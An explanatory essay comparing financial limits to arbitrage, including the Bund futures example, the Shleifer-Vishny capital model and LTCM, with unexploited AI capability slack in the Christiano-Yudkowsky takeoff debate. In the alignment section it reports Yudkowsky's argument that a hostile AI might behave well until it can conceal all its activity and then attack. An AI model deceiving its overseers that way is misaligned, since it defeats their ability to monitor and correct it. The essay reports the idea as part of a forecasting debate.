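# Limits to arbitrage in finance and the persistence of unexploited slack in AI

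## What arbitrage is, what AI slack is, and why they are compared

Limits to arbitrage are the costs, risks and constraints that stop informed traders from removing a mispricing. A mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the cash it will pay. Economists study these limits because some mispricings last for months even though people can see them and would profit by removing them.

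People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar puzzle. At any given time, there is probably some capability that no laboratory has built but that one could build with published methods, existing chips or available money. This is AI slack, which much of the literature calls an overhang. If slack piles up and someone then uses it all at once, AI capability could make a discontinuous jump, rising far above the earlier trend in a short time. Such jumps are less likely if people seeking profit use up slack as it appears, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others expect. This expectation resembles a well-known claim about financial markets, so economists' work on where that claim fails may help identify the expectation's weak points.

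### Arbitrage in the textbook and on the exchange

A textbook arbitrageur buys an asset where it is cheap and at the same time sells it where it is expensive. The trade needs no capital, because the sale pays for the purchase, and it carries no risk, because what he receives on the asset he bought covers what he owes on the asset he sold. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, start from this textbook case, then work through one of the simplest realistic trades and find that it needs capital from the start and can lose money along the way.

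The trade uses futures on Bunds, the bonds of the German federal government. A futures contract commits its two parties to exchange something on a later date at a price they agree today. Suppose two identical contracts, each for bonds with a face value of DM250,000 (Deutschmarks, the German currency of the time), trade on exchanges in London and Frankfurt. The London contract sells for DM240,000 and the Frankfurt contract for DM245,000. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On the delivery date, the bonds he receives under one contract satisfy the other, so he stands to gain DM5,000 however bond prices move in the meantime.

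Before he can collect the DM5,000, he must deposit margin with each exchange to cover possible losses. London requires DM3,000 and Frankfurt DM3,500, for a total of DM6,500. If both prices then move to DM242,500, each exchange credits him with DM2,500. He closes both positions and takes back his deposit, having made DM5,000 on DM6,500 of capital.

Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, doubling the gap to DM10,000. The Frankfurt exchange now charges the arbitrageur DM5,000 to pay the party on the other side of his contract, so he has put DM11,500 in cash into the trade and received nothing back. If he can make this payment, and any others required if the gap widens again, he still ends up with his DM5,000 profit. Otherwise he has to close the trade at a loss of DM5,000, just when a newcomer with cash could enter the same trade for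 twice the original gain.

The real Bund contracts in London and Frankfurt had somewhat different trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so the bonds an arbitrageur delivered could turn out to be worth more than the bonds he received. Shleifer and Vishny call this kind of trade risk arbitrage and put most real arbitrage in bond and stock markets in this category. In practice, arbitrage means any informed bet against a mispricing. Its profit depends on convergence, the return of the price to fundamental value, and the arbitrageur has to stay solvent until then.

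### Why efficient markets need arbitrageurs

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect available information, so that no known trade beats the market after costs and risk. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defined an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. He pointed out that this wording is too general to test, and he made it testable with an assumption about returns. Let Φ stand for the information available today, and let z stand for a security's return over the next period minus the return that investors should expect given its risk. The hypothesis then becomes:

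E(z | Φ) = 0

In words, nobody who trades on Φ alone can expect to earn more than the risk of the trade warrants. Fama acknowledged that when a test of this condition fails, the market may be inefficient, or the tester may have the wrong theory of what return the risk warrants.

Fama sorted the tests by what Φ contains. Weak-form tests use only past prices. Semi-strong tests use other public information, such as earnings announcements. Strong-form tests check whether anyone has a monopoly on information that matters for prices. He found no important evidence against the hypothesis in the weak and semi-strong tests and limited evidence against it in the strong-form tests. But he called the hypothesis an extreme null and did not expect it to be literally true.

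Prices become efficient only through the efforts of traders. The finance professor John Cochrane describes the mechanism in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*. When a signal suggests that an asset will be worth more than its current price, competing traders buy it, which raises the price until it matches the signal. If those traders are absent or cannot buy enough, the price does not fully reflect the signal.

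As Shleifer and Vishny read Fama's early work, the hypothesis implicitly assumes a very large number of tiny arbitrageurs, each staking so little on any one trade that neither risk nor lack of capital holds them back. They object that the people who know enough to spot a mispricing are few and specialised, and that most of them trade with money from outsiders who understand little of what they do. Shleifer and Vishny's own model depends on how those outsiders respond to losses.

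The objection has to be reconciled with strong empirical evidence. According to Cochrane, simple trading rules forecast stock prices essentially no better than luck, and professional fund managers do not systematically outperform a passively managed, diversified portfolio. He gives inside information as a clear exception. Share prices usually react strongly when it comes out, which means they had not fully incorporated it before.

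### Four families of limits

Prices sometimes move for reasons that have little to do with value. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys the theory of why arbitrageurs fail to undo such moves. One of its examples is the addition of stocks to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Between 1989 and 2000, a stock rose by an average of 5.45% on the day its addition was announced, and by a further 3.45% before the day it joined. Gromb and Vayanos doubt that the announcement reveals that much about the company. Funds that follow the index want to hold the stock, and their buying is the more likely cause.

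An arbitrageur could bet against such a rise. The survey groups the obstacles in his way into four families:

- Risk deters him because the asset's payoff may go against him, or because other people's buying and selling may move the price further away before he closes the trade.
- Short-selling costs fall on anyone who bets against an overpriced asset, since he has to borrow the asset in order to sell it, and the loan can be expensive.
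- Leverage and margin constraints cap the position that he can build with borrowed money, because lenders demand collateral against the losses he might suffer.
- Limits on equity capital bind when the investors in his fund will not supply more money, or when they withdraw what they have supplied after poor returns.

A small model in the survey shows how risk alone can keep a price wrong. Outside investors want to buy u shares of an asset, and arbitrageurs sell the shares to them. If arbitrageurs face no other limit, the price settles at:

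price = expected payoff + α σ² (1 − ρ²) u

Here α is the arbitrageurs' risk aversion, σ is the standard deviation of the asset's payoff, and ρ is the correlation between that payoff and the payoff of a second, correctly priced asset that they can use as a hedge. If the second asset has an identical payoff, ρ is 1 and the mispricing disappears, however many shares the outsiders want. If no similar asset exists, ρ is 0 and the arbitrageurs bear the whole risk, so they will take the other side of the outsiders' trades only when the price is far from the asset's value. Mispricing should therefore be largest in volatile assets with no close substitute.

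### What counts as AI slack

AI slack is capability that nobody has built but that someone could build with unused hardware, known but unapplied methods, or unspent money.

*Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes the hardware case, in which enough computers to run many copies of a powerful AI system already exist by the time someone writes its software. Suppose a company owns ten thousand video-processing chips, and a new program can do useful office work on a single one of them. The company could run ten thousand copies the next day. If the software had come while suitable hardware was still expensive, the first such system would have been costly and remained rare for a while.

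As an example of unapplied methods, *Computing overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, cites an American presidential advisory council's finding that computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. A factory that bought a new computer in 2003 but kept its 1988 algorithm would have had the thousandfold gain from hardware and missed the gain from better algorithms. The figure covers fifteen years of progress on one problem, so it doesn't measure how much slack was available at any one time.

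Unspent money matters because a laboratory can often improve a model by using more computation in its training run, in which the model learns from data. Another LessWrong page, *Taboo compute overhang*, proposes defining a compute overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. For example, a laboratory's largest run might cost $10 million, even though its method is known to improve with scale and its backers would pay $100 million if asked. The slack is the difference between its current model and the one that $100 million would buy.

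The three sources multiply one another. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, every idle chip and unspent dollar can support ten times as much of the same work, so one published idea can increase the slack without anyone buying anything.

None of this covers a capability that nobody yet knows how to reach, although the word "overhang" often does. *Taboo compute overhang* describes asking several friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It argues that this concept is useless. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI, so a claim about hardware is informative only if it also specifies the methods. A commenter on the same page defends a middle case, in which the field is one or a few easily found insights away from building human-level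 AI far more cheaply than the largest training runs to date.

That middle case may matter a great deal for forecasts, but it falls outside AI slack. An investor can pay people to search for a missing insight but cannot pay them to apply it before it is found. The planning algorithms of 2003 were still undiscovered in 1988, and by 2003 they were slack for any factory that had not adopted them. The same distinction applies in finance between a mispricing and tomorrow's news. As Cochrane notes, an efficient market does not have to be clairvoyant. The distinction is less clear in AI because a method that works in a small published experiment may not work in a system a thousand times larger. Until someone tries it, people can reasonably disagree about whether the gain is available.

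### The proposed correspondence

Someone who expects profit-seekers to use up slack as traders use up mispricings is matching the parts of a financial market to the parts of the AI industry in roughly this way:

| Financial market | AI |
|---|---|
| Mispricing | AI slack |
| Fundamental value | The capability that existing knowledge, hardware and money allow |
| Arbitrageur | A laboratory, or an investor who funds one |
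| Convergence | The building of the system |
| Public information | Published results |
| Inside information | A laboratory's secrets |

The last two rows narrow the claim to visible slack, meaning AI slack that outsiders can infer from published results. The claim that profit-seekers soon use up this slack corresponds to the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which has held up better than the strong form. A laboratory's private discovery could still surprise everyone else, as inside information does when it reaches the stock market.

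The main difference between the two columns is how people make money. A trader earns money when a price moves, whereas a builder has to make a product that works and sell it. Once the Bund arbitrageur holds his two contracts, he profits from convergence no matter who causes it, so he benefits if other traders follow him into the trade. A laboratory that sees slack has to buy or rent chips, hire engineers, train a system that may disappoint, and then find customers. If a rival builds the same system, the slack also disappears, but the laboratory earns nothing from that and may lose customers. The laboratory also has no equivalent of the second Bund contract, an asset that would gain whatever the project lost.

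Building AI systems also takes time, whereas two futures prices can meet as soon as enough people trade. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for developers who had completed a run of 10^27 a year earlier, though the piece doesn't estimate how much better. If this is right, a laboratory that suddenly received a fortune could not exploit all of the slack at once, because some of it is available only to developers who have done the intermediate work.

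An investor in an AI company may be trading its shares or funding its work. A person who buys existing shares is a trader. He profits if the share price rises, but his money goes to the previous shareholder and buys no chips. A person who buys newly issued shares gives the company money to build with. The two activities are connected through share prices. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that market prices help determine which companies and projects obtain capital. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, suggests that economists chose the word "efficient" partly because of this link with the allocation of resources.

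Investors could price every AI company correctly while a great deal of slack remained. Cochrane insists that informational efficiency means only that prices reflect available information. That information can include the fact that a company will leave an opportunity unused for years.

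## The argument that visible AI slack is used up gradually

The claim that slack disappears gradually needs an argument about the people who build and fund AI systems. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument of this kind in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that weaker system will already change the world a great deal.

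"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to having overwhelming ones. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog account of the debate, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. It also reports that Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

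### Half the money, six months earlier

The most important step for slack is about fundraising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks takeoff could be very sudden, reviewed the essay section by section in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes the fundraising argument. Suppose someone can raise $X to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) powerful enough to take over the world. Christiano reasons that it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 six months earlier and train a system that would merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He similarly argues that if a system would give its developer a decisive military advantage, a rival could have spent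 less money earlier to gain a smaller advantage and used it to take the developer's assets.

The same reasoning applies to the half-sized system. If $X/2 was worth raising, then $X/4 was worth raising six months before that, and so on back to the systems already on sale. Spending that doubled every six months would grow from $100 million to about $100 billion in five years, which is fast but not discontinuous. A discontinuous jump would require that, at some step, either a smaller system would have been profitable and nobody built it, or the smaller system was not worth building.

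To show how odd it would be for people to ignore a profitable step, Astral Codex Ten imagines a company that keeps designing better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. This looks like a sudden leap in ability, but it could only happen if the chief executive had ignored an obvious source of profit for years. Christiano expects AI companies to care a great deal about how useful their products are, so he thinks that if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will make it early and no overhang will form.

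### Five premises

The argument relies on five premises:

1. Someone who is able to act sees the slack.
2. Partial use of the slack brings a roughly proportionate return.
3. Whoever acts keeps enough of the gain to make it worthwhile.
4. Money and other inputs, such as chips and engineers, are available.
5. Rivals can act too, so no single owner can leave the slack unused.

If all five hold, little slack remains among the most capable systems, and nobody can jump far ahead by using it. Less advanced projects can still make sudden gains. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a standard technique for making training more stable. Christiano agreed that this would happen to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it to happen to the leading ones, because their developers have already made the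 easy improvements.

In finance, the premise about proportionate returns is true almost automatically. An arbitrageur who can afford five pairs of Bund contracts instead of ten makes half the profit, because each pair pays DM5,000 regardless of how many others he holds. But half an AI system may be worth nothing. The comparison with finance is therefore of little use in judging this premise, which is the one Yudkowsky attacked hardest.

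### When the half-sized run pays

Much depends on the shape of the returns. In a hypothetical example, a full-sized training run costs $10 billion, and its system earns $30 billion in its first six months. A half-sized run costs $5 billion and finishes six months earlier, so its system can earn money for six months before the larger one replaces it.

On a smooth return curve, a training run of any size brings in three dollars of revenue per dollar of cost. On a threshold curve, a run that costs less than $8 billion brings in only ten cents per dollar, and a larger run brings in three dollars.

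| Cost of run | Revenue, smooth curve | Profit, smooth curve | Revenue, threshold curve | Profit, threshold curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $5 billion | $0.25 billion | −$2.25 billion |
| $5 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |

If returns are smooth, the half-sized run makes $10 billion, and somebody should already have made $5 billion from a run half that size. If there is a threshold instead, both of the smaller runs lose money. Investors who know this will wait until someone can raise $8 billion, and the first profitable system will earn $24 billion after earlier systems earned next to nothing.

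The half-sized system does not have to earn half as much as the full-sized one. Let V be the full-sized system's revenue over six months, and let f be the fraction of V that the half-sized system earns. The half-sized run pays if:

f > (X/2) / V

If X is $10 billion and V is $30 billion, f has to be more than one sixth. If V is $300 billion, f only has to be more than one sixtieth. The more the final prize is worth relative to its cost, the less the weaker system has to achieve before someone will pay for it.

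But a return that is good enough for investors may still be too small to prevent a jump. Suppose V is $300 billion, and the half-sized system costs $5 billion and earns 2 per cent of V, or $6 billion. That is a profit, so someone builds it. Six months later, the full-sized system earns fifty times as much. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires the precursor to be profitable and its effects to be fairly close in size to those of the system that follows.

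Investors also must decide without knowing which curve they are on. With V back at $30 billion, the half-sized run breaks even on average if they assign the smooth curve a probability of about 31 per cent. If they fund it and the threshold curve is the true one, they lose $4.5 billion on a system that was $3 billion short of working. They may then refuse to pay for the larger run that would have succeeded.

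### Most of the ideas, little of the impact

Yudkowsky's general complaint is that the argument assumes that three different things rise together: the technology in a system, what the system can think through, and its effect on the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value. He also asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

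The Amazon example is weaker than it looks. A shop almost as good as Amazon may have few customers because Amazon exists, whereas Christiano's half-sized system has six months without a better competitor. The Bitcoin example is more relevant because it is about a predecessor.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the evolution of humans. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. Chimpanzees had little more effect on the world than monkeys did, but humans built spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology. It could therefore leave large gains in those abilities unrealized until a few simple changes produced them. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects the usefulness of AI to improve more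 steadily.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers and evolution select for different things, but he thinks the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were also able to build nuclear plants, so a fairly small change in design can make a great many tasks possible at once. Developers looking for useful systems may find such a design sooner than evolution did, but they may still gain many new abilities at once when they do. The reply is good to that extent, but the human case does not establish how common such designs are or whether AI developers will find one.

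In a second conversation a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky got closer to the source of the disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggested that Christiano expects the major new ideas to come while systems are still weak. On this view, the first product is poor, like the Wright brothers' plane, and people then spend a long time enlarging it and making routine improvements. Christiano said this sounded roughly right. Thresholds would still exist, but developers would cross them early, when little is at stake. In the invented example, the threshold would be at $8 million instead of $8 billion.

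### Machines that improve themselves

*Takeoff speeds* holds that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not work so smoothly even in simple models, and he compared it with a nuclear pile. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n rounds, the size of the reaction relative to its starting size is:

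kⁿ

After ten thousand rounds, a reaction with a k of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a k of 1.001 grows to about 22,000 times its original size. A difference of 0.2 per cent in k therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. If self-improvement in AI works the same way, a system just below the threshold might be of little use, while a very similar system just above it might improve at an accelerating rate.

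How sudden this would be depends on the length of each round. At a k of 1.001, the reaction takes about 700 rounds to double, and each round in a nuclear pile lasts a small fraction of a second. If an AI system needed a week for each round of self-improvement, doubling would take more than thirteen years. The nuclear comparison supports a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are short or the first self-improving system is well above the threshold.

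Christiano suggests asking how long any given AI system would need to reach runaway growth without human help. He expects this time to fall gradually as systems improve, so a system that could do it in two hours would come years after one that needed two years. AI would take over from human researchers when both were making progress at about the same speed. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next two doublings might take six months and then three.

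In Christiano and colleagues, Cotra thought that both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect the required time to drop at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be fairly small, while Christiano expects it to be large and then to shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. Appealing to the profit motive cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about how the technology behaves. If Yudkowsky is right, AI would still make a jump even if investors took every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared.

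### Products that nobody may sell or control

Yudkowsky also doubts that the weaker systems would earn much even if they worked. He points out that designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it can take years, so faster design is worth little. He says a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations is almost worthless economically, although it could be valuable in a new city designed around it. An AI powerful enough to get around regulators would not face these delays. Revenue could therefore stay low while capability rose, and AI's impact could then leap.

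Christiano answered by listing industries where he thought AI could do a lot: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and other data-centre equipment. He thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year from existing spending on technology research alone. Cotra added shipping logistics, and noted that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips. These replies seem strong enough to defend the claim that many weaker systems could be profitable. Investors do not need permission to sell in every market, and delays in housing and medicine would matter less if they could sell to chipmakers.

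A developer who wants to sell a weaker system must also be able to control it. Yudkowsky objects that the $X/2 step assumes that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is easy even for the most powerful systems. He adds that an AI with hostile aims might behave well while it could conceal only 95 per cent of its activity, then attack once it could conceal all of it. Outsiders would see a sudden change even though the AI's capability had grown gradually.

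### Why Go jumped

One of Yudkowsky's main examples of a break in a trend is AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Christiano attributes the break to how little people had spent on playing Go well. Individual programmers had set the earlier standard, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked.

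Christiano (in Christiano and colleagues) tried to measure the jump using Elo ratings, which estimate how often one player will beat another. He thought Go programs had been gaining around 200 points a year. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above the system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress at the old rate, which by Christiano's calculation put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. More powerful hardware explained at least two of those years, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano first said the system was about five years ahead, but his final best guess was ten.

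A ten-year lead is a large jump, so the case for gradual progress depends on Christiano's explanation of it. He expects AGI to come from an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research, where a new team cannot get that far ahead, as DeepMind did in Go. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed course. In both cases, slack would have built up before someone used it.

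Yudkowsky doubts that a large industry will be spending its money in the right place. Companies were already investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but he knew of no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips trying to build a similar system. The Wright brothers likewise accounted for a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel. Christiano replied that inventions like the Wright brothers' plane need a lot of improvement before they matter, and that they attract money and people along the way. He conceded that the atomic bomb is a harder case for him than almost any other technology, but noted that the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars.

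The claim that jumps occur where little money was spent risks being circular, because in hindsight a successful project can nearly always be described so narrowly that no one else was working in its field. The claim is useful as a forecast only if someone specifies the field and measures the spending in it before the jump. Christiano's forecast specifies a broad field, AI research as a whole. Yudkowsky objects that the decisive work may take place in a small part of that field.

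### Kokotajlo's converse

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster of AI progress, reversed the argument. He reasoned that if a modest increase in computation would be enough to produce extremely powerful AI, then the AI industry is not an efficient market, because investors in an efficient market would not leave such large gains unused.

Kokotajlo started from a model of Cotra's that estimates how much computation people would need to build transformative AI with the ideas they already have. He thought it fairly likely that they would need less than ten million times the amount then in use. He also compared Christiano's forecast with the state of the economy in 2021. Under that forecast, if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, world output should double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029, and some acceleration should probably be visible already. Kokotajlo saw none. Christiano and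 Cotra mostly took this as evidence that AGI would not come so soon, while Kokotajlo mostly took it as evidence against a slow takeoff.

The logic is sound, but a factor of ten million is too large for it to apply. Suppose the largest training run costs $10 million. A run a hundred times as large would cost $1 billion, which a big company could pay. If public evidence already showed that this run would produce a world-changing system, the industry would be missing an enormous opportunity. A run ten million times as large would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. No company could pay for that, so the industry isn't missing a chance to profit. The investment would make sense only after chips or methods became much cheaper, and competition could use up the slack gradually as that happened.

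The converse also depends on what investors could have known. In 2021, a reasonable investor might have doubted that a hundred times more computation would be enough, even if it later proved to be enough.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. One reason is that unused chips and money would have fewer years to accumulate. This is compatible with part of Kokotajlo's argument, because even if an early date left less time for slack to build up, the absence of any acceleration shortly before that date would still count against Christiano's forecast.

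### What finance has to say about the other premises

Yudkowsky compared AI with the stock market. During the second conversation, in September 2021, share prices were falling amid news about the Chinese company Evergrande that he had been reading for several weeks. He asked why investors should make AI's effects arrive early and smoothly when they had not done so for share prices, even though the stock market has far more participants and lower barriers to entry. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen by only 1.5 per cent between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down by 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a movement of about 2 per cent was close to noise, but said he had meant the wider swings around it.

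Evergrande is poor evidence of inefficiency, since prices in an efficient market also fall suddenly when there is bad news. The comparison is still useful because economists have studied how informed investors fail to act, and their explanations are relevant to the other four premises.

The argument assumes that someone sees the slack, but in finance, finding a mispricing takes work, and people will do it only if they can earn back the cost. Yudkowsky similarly says that Christiano's argument leaves no room for "secrets" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, meaning things that people could find out but few know. For the argument to hold, every profitable path towards AGI would need investors as soon as anyone knew it was profitable.

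Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs face capital constraints because they depend on outsiders who may withdraw their money after a loss. An AI laboratory's backers may do the same after a disappointing training run. Christiano mentioned a shortage of "smart money" as one limit on how much people would invest in AI. Noise-trader risk, the danger that other people's mistakes will push a price further from an asset's value, also matters if a laboratory has to raise money while investors are too pessimistic.

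Research on bubbles suggests that even many informed rivals may not correct an inflated price, because a trader who knows that an asset is overpriced may make more money by holding it for a while than by betting against it at once. In AI, investor enthusiasm may instead help use up slack, because a laboratory can use overpriced shares to pay for chips and training runs.

A builder's incentive to use up slack depends partly on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Yudkowsky noted that competing sellers of an AI coding tool may earn much less than the tool is worth to its users. This creates a tension in Christiano's argument, which depends on there being enough rivals that nobody can leave slack unused. The more easily rivals can build the same system, the less each of them gains by building it first.

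## Capital constraints: needing other people's money

The argument for gradual progress assumes that anyone who sees a profitable step can pay for it. Traders often cannot, because they use clients' money, and the clients may withdraw it after a loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model of this problem, arbitrageurs know exactly what an asset is worth and when its price will reach that value, but they still sell some of it when it is cheapest.

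### A certain profit that clients will not wait for

The model has one asset and three dates. On date 3 everyone learns the asset's fundamental value, V, and the price moves to V. Until then the price depends partly on noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs or on pressures unrelated to value. In this case they are too pessimistic. Arbitrageurs know V and bet against the noise traders with clients' money. The clients do not know V and do not understand the arbitrageurs' strategy well enough to check it.

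Let S measure the noise traders' pessimism, so that they spend V − S on the asset. Only one unit of the asset exists, so its price equals the total that people spend on it. If arbitrageurs manage an amount F and invest all of it, the price on date 1 or date 2 is:

p = V − S + F

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, the asset's fundamental value V is 1, the noise traders' initial pessimism S is 0.3, and the arbitrageurs' initial funds F are 0.2. The noise traders spend 0.7 and the arbitrageurs 0.2, which makes the price 0.90. Anyone who buys at that price and holds until date 3, when the price equals V, is certain to earn about 11 per cent.

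On date 2 the noise traders may recover their senses, in which case the price goes straight to 1. Or their pessimism may deepen, with S rising to 0.4. The price then falls, the arbitrageurs lose money on what they hold, and their clients react. A number, a, describes the reaction. For every 1 per cent that the arbitrageurs lose, the money they manage shrinks by a per cent:

F₂ = F₁ × [1 − a(1 − p₂/p₁)]

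If a is 1, the arbitrageurs' funds shrink only by their trading losses. If a is greater than 1, clients also withdraw money. The example sets a at 1.2.

The date 2 price depends on the arbitrageurs' funds and the funds depend on the price, so the two equations must be solved together. The solution is a price of 0.7636 and funds of 0.1636. Buying at date 2 and holding until date 3 now earns 31 per cent, almost three times as much as before, but the arbitrageurs who know this have less money to invest.

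The table compares this result with what would happen if clients reacted differently. The last two rows use the same equations for more nervous clients, on the assumption that arbitrageurs still invest everything on date 1.

| Clients' reaction to the loss | Arbitrageurs' funds on date 2 | Price on date 2 | Return from waiting until date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace the lost money | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25% |
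| They neither add nor withdraw money (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 30% |
| They withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 31% |
| They withdraw more (a = 2) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 39% |
| They withdraw everything that is left (a = 3) | 0 | 0.600 | 67% |

When a is 1.2, the price is 0.036 lower than it would be if clients replaced the lost money. About 0.029 of that comes from the unreplaced loss, and only the small remainder comes from withdrawals. But withdrawals do turn the arbitrageurs from holders into sellers. They own 22.2 per cent of the asset on date 1. They would raise that share to 25 per cent if clients replaced the loss, and would keep it unchanged if a were 1. With a at 1.2, they cut it to 21.4 per cent.

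Arbitrageurs who foresee this may hold back some cash. In the example, they do so if they think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 per cent. At 50 per cent, they invest only 0.174 on date 1, and the price is 0.874 instead of 0.90. The asset is therefore cheaper even before anyone has lost or withdrawn money.

The clients are acting reasonably, because they cannot tell whether a poor result came from bad luck, deeper pessimism among noise traders, or an incompetent arbitrageur. If they knew that all arbitrageurs were equally skilled, they would take a loss as a sign that better returns were coming. An arbitrageur could try to reassure them by offering to cover part of any further loss, but he may not have the money to keep that promise, and an incompetent rival could make the same offer.

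Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As the shares fell, many investors who specialised in cheap stocks bought heavily. The shares kept falling, many of these investors lost most of the money they managed, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but many of these investors' funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

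Funding that depends on past returns does not always make mispricing worse. If the price recovers part of the way before date 3, arbitrageurs make money, clients give them more to invest, and the extra buying speeds up the rest of the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny draw no general conclusion about the average effect, but they make a firmer claim about extreme cases, in which arbitrageurs have already invested everything when the mispricing gets worse.

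### Long-Term Capital Management

A year after Shleifer and Vishny published their model, the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed in much the way they had described. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Many of its trades resembled the Bund trade, but the price gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to earn a worthwhile return.

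LTCM began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of capital. In August, Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and frightened investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily traded bonds. This widened the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. By the end of the month, the fund's capital had fallen to about $2.3 billion, but it still held more than $125 billion of assets. The $2.4 billion loss equalled only 2 per cent of those assets but half of the fund's own money.

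John Meriwether, LTCM's founder, wrote to his investors at the beginning of September to report the losses. He told them that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever had and invited them to put in more money, but he could not raise enough. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund. They closed its positions over the following year or so and got their money back with a modest profit.

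Meriwether's letter is what an arbitrageur in the model would write on date 2, but borrowing, rather than client withdrawals, brought LTCM down. Its investors had agreed to limits on how quickly they could withdraw their money, but the firms on the other side of its trades could demand more collateral as prices moved against it. Shleifer and Vishny had also expected that lenders might force as many sales as clients do, since lenders usually want their money back as soon as the collateral falls close to the value of the debt.

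The banks' profit suggests that someone with enough cash in September 1998 could make money from positions that LTCM could no longer afford, though it does not prove that the trades were good ones at the start of that year.

### Money that stays

Arbitrageurs who know that clients may leave can try to prevent it in advance. In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar model arbitrageurs who choose how to finance themselves before they start trading. Some always obtain funding, even when investors have little information about the market, while others obtain it only when information is good.

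A fund with guaranteed money should therefore rebound more strongly after a bad period, because it can hold on to its cheap assets. The rebound should be smaller if many other funds also have guaranteed money, because they keep the assets from becoming so cheap. In the Shleifer and Vishny example, a single fund with guaranteed money would earn 31 per cent between dates 2 and 3 while the others were selling. If every fund had guaranteed money, the price would fall only to 0.771 and each would earn just under 30 per cent. Hombert and Thesmar tested the predictions on hedge funds, some of which restrict withdrawals, and found that funds with guaranteed money tended to recover more strongly after poor performance.

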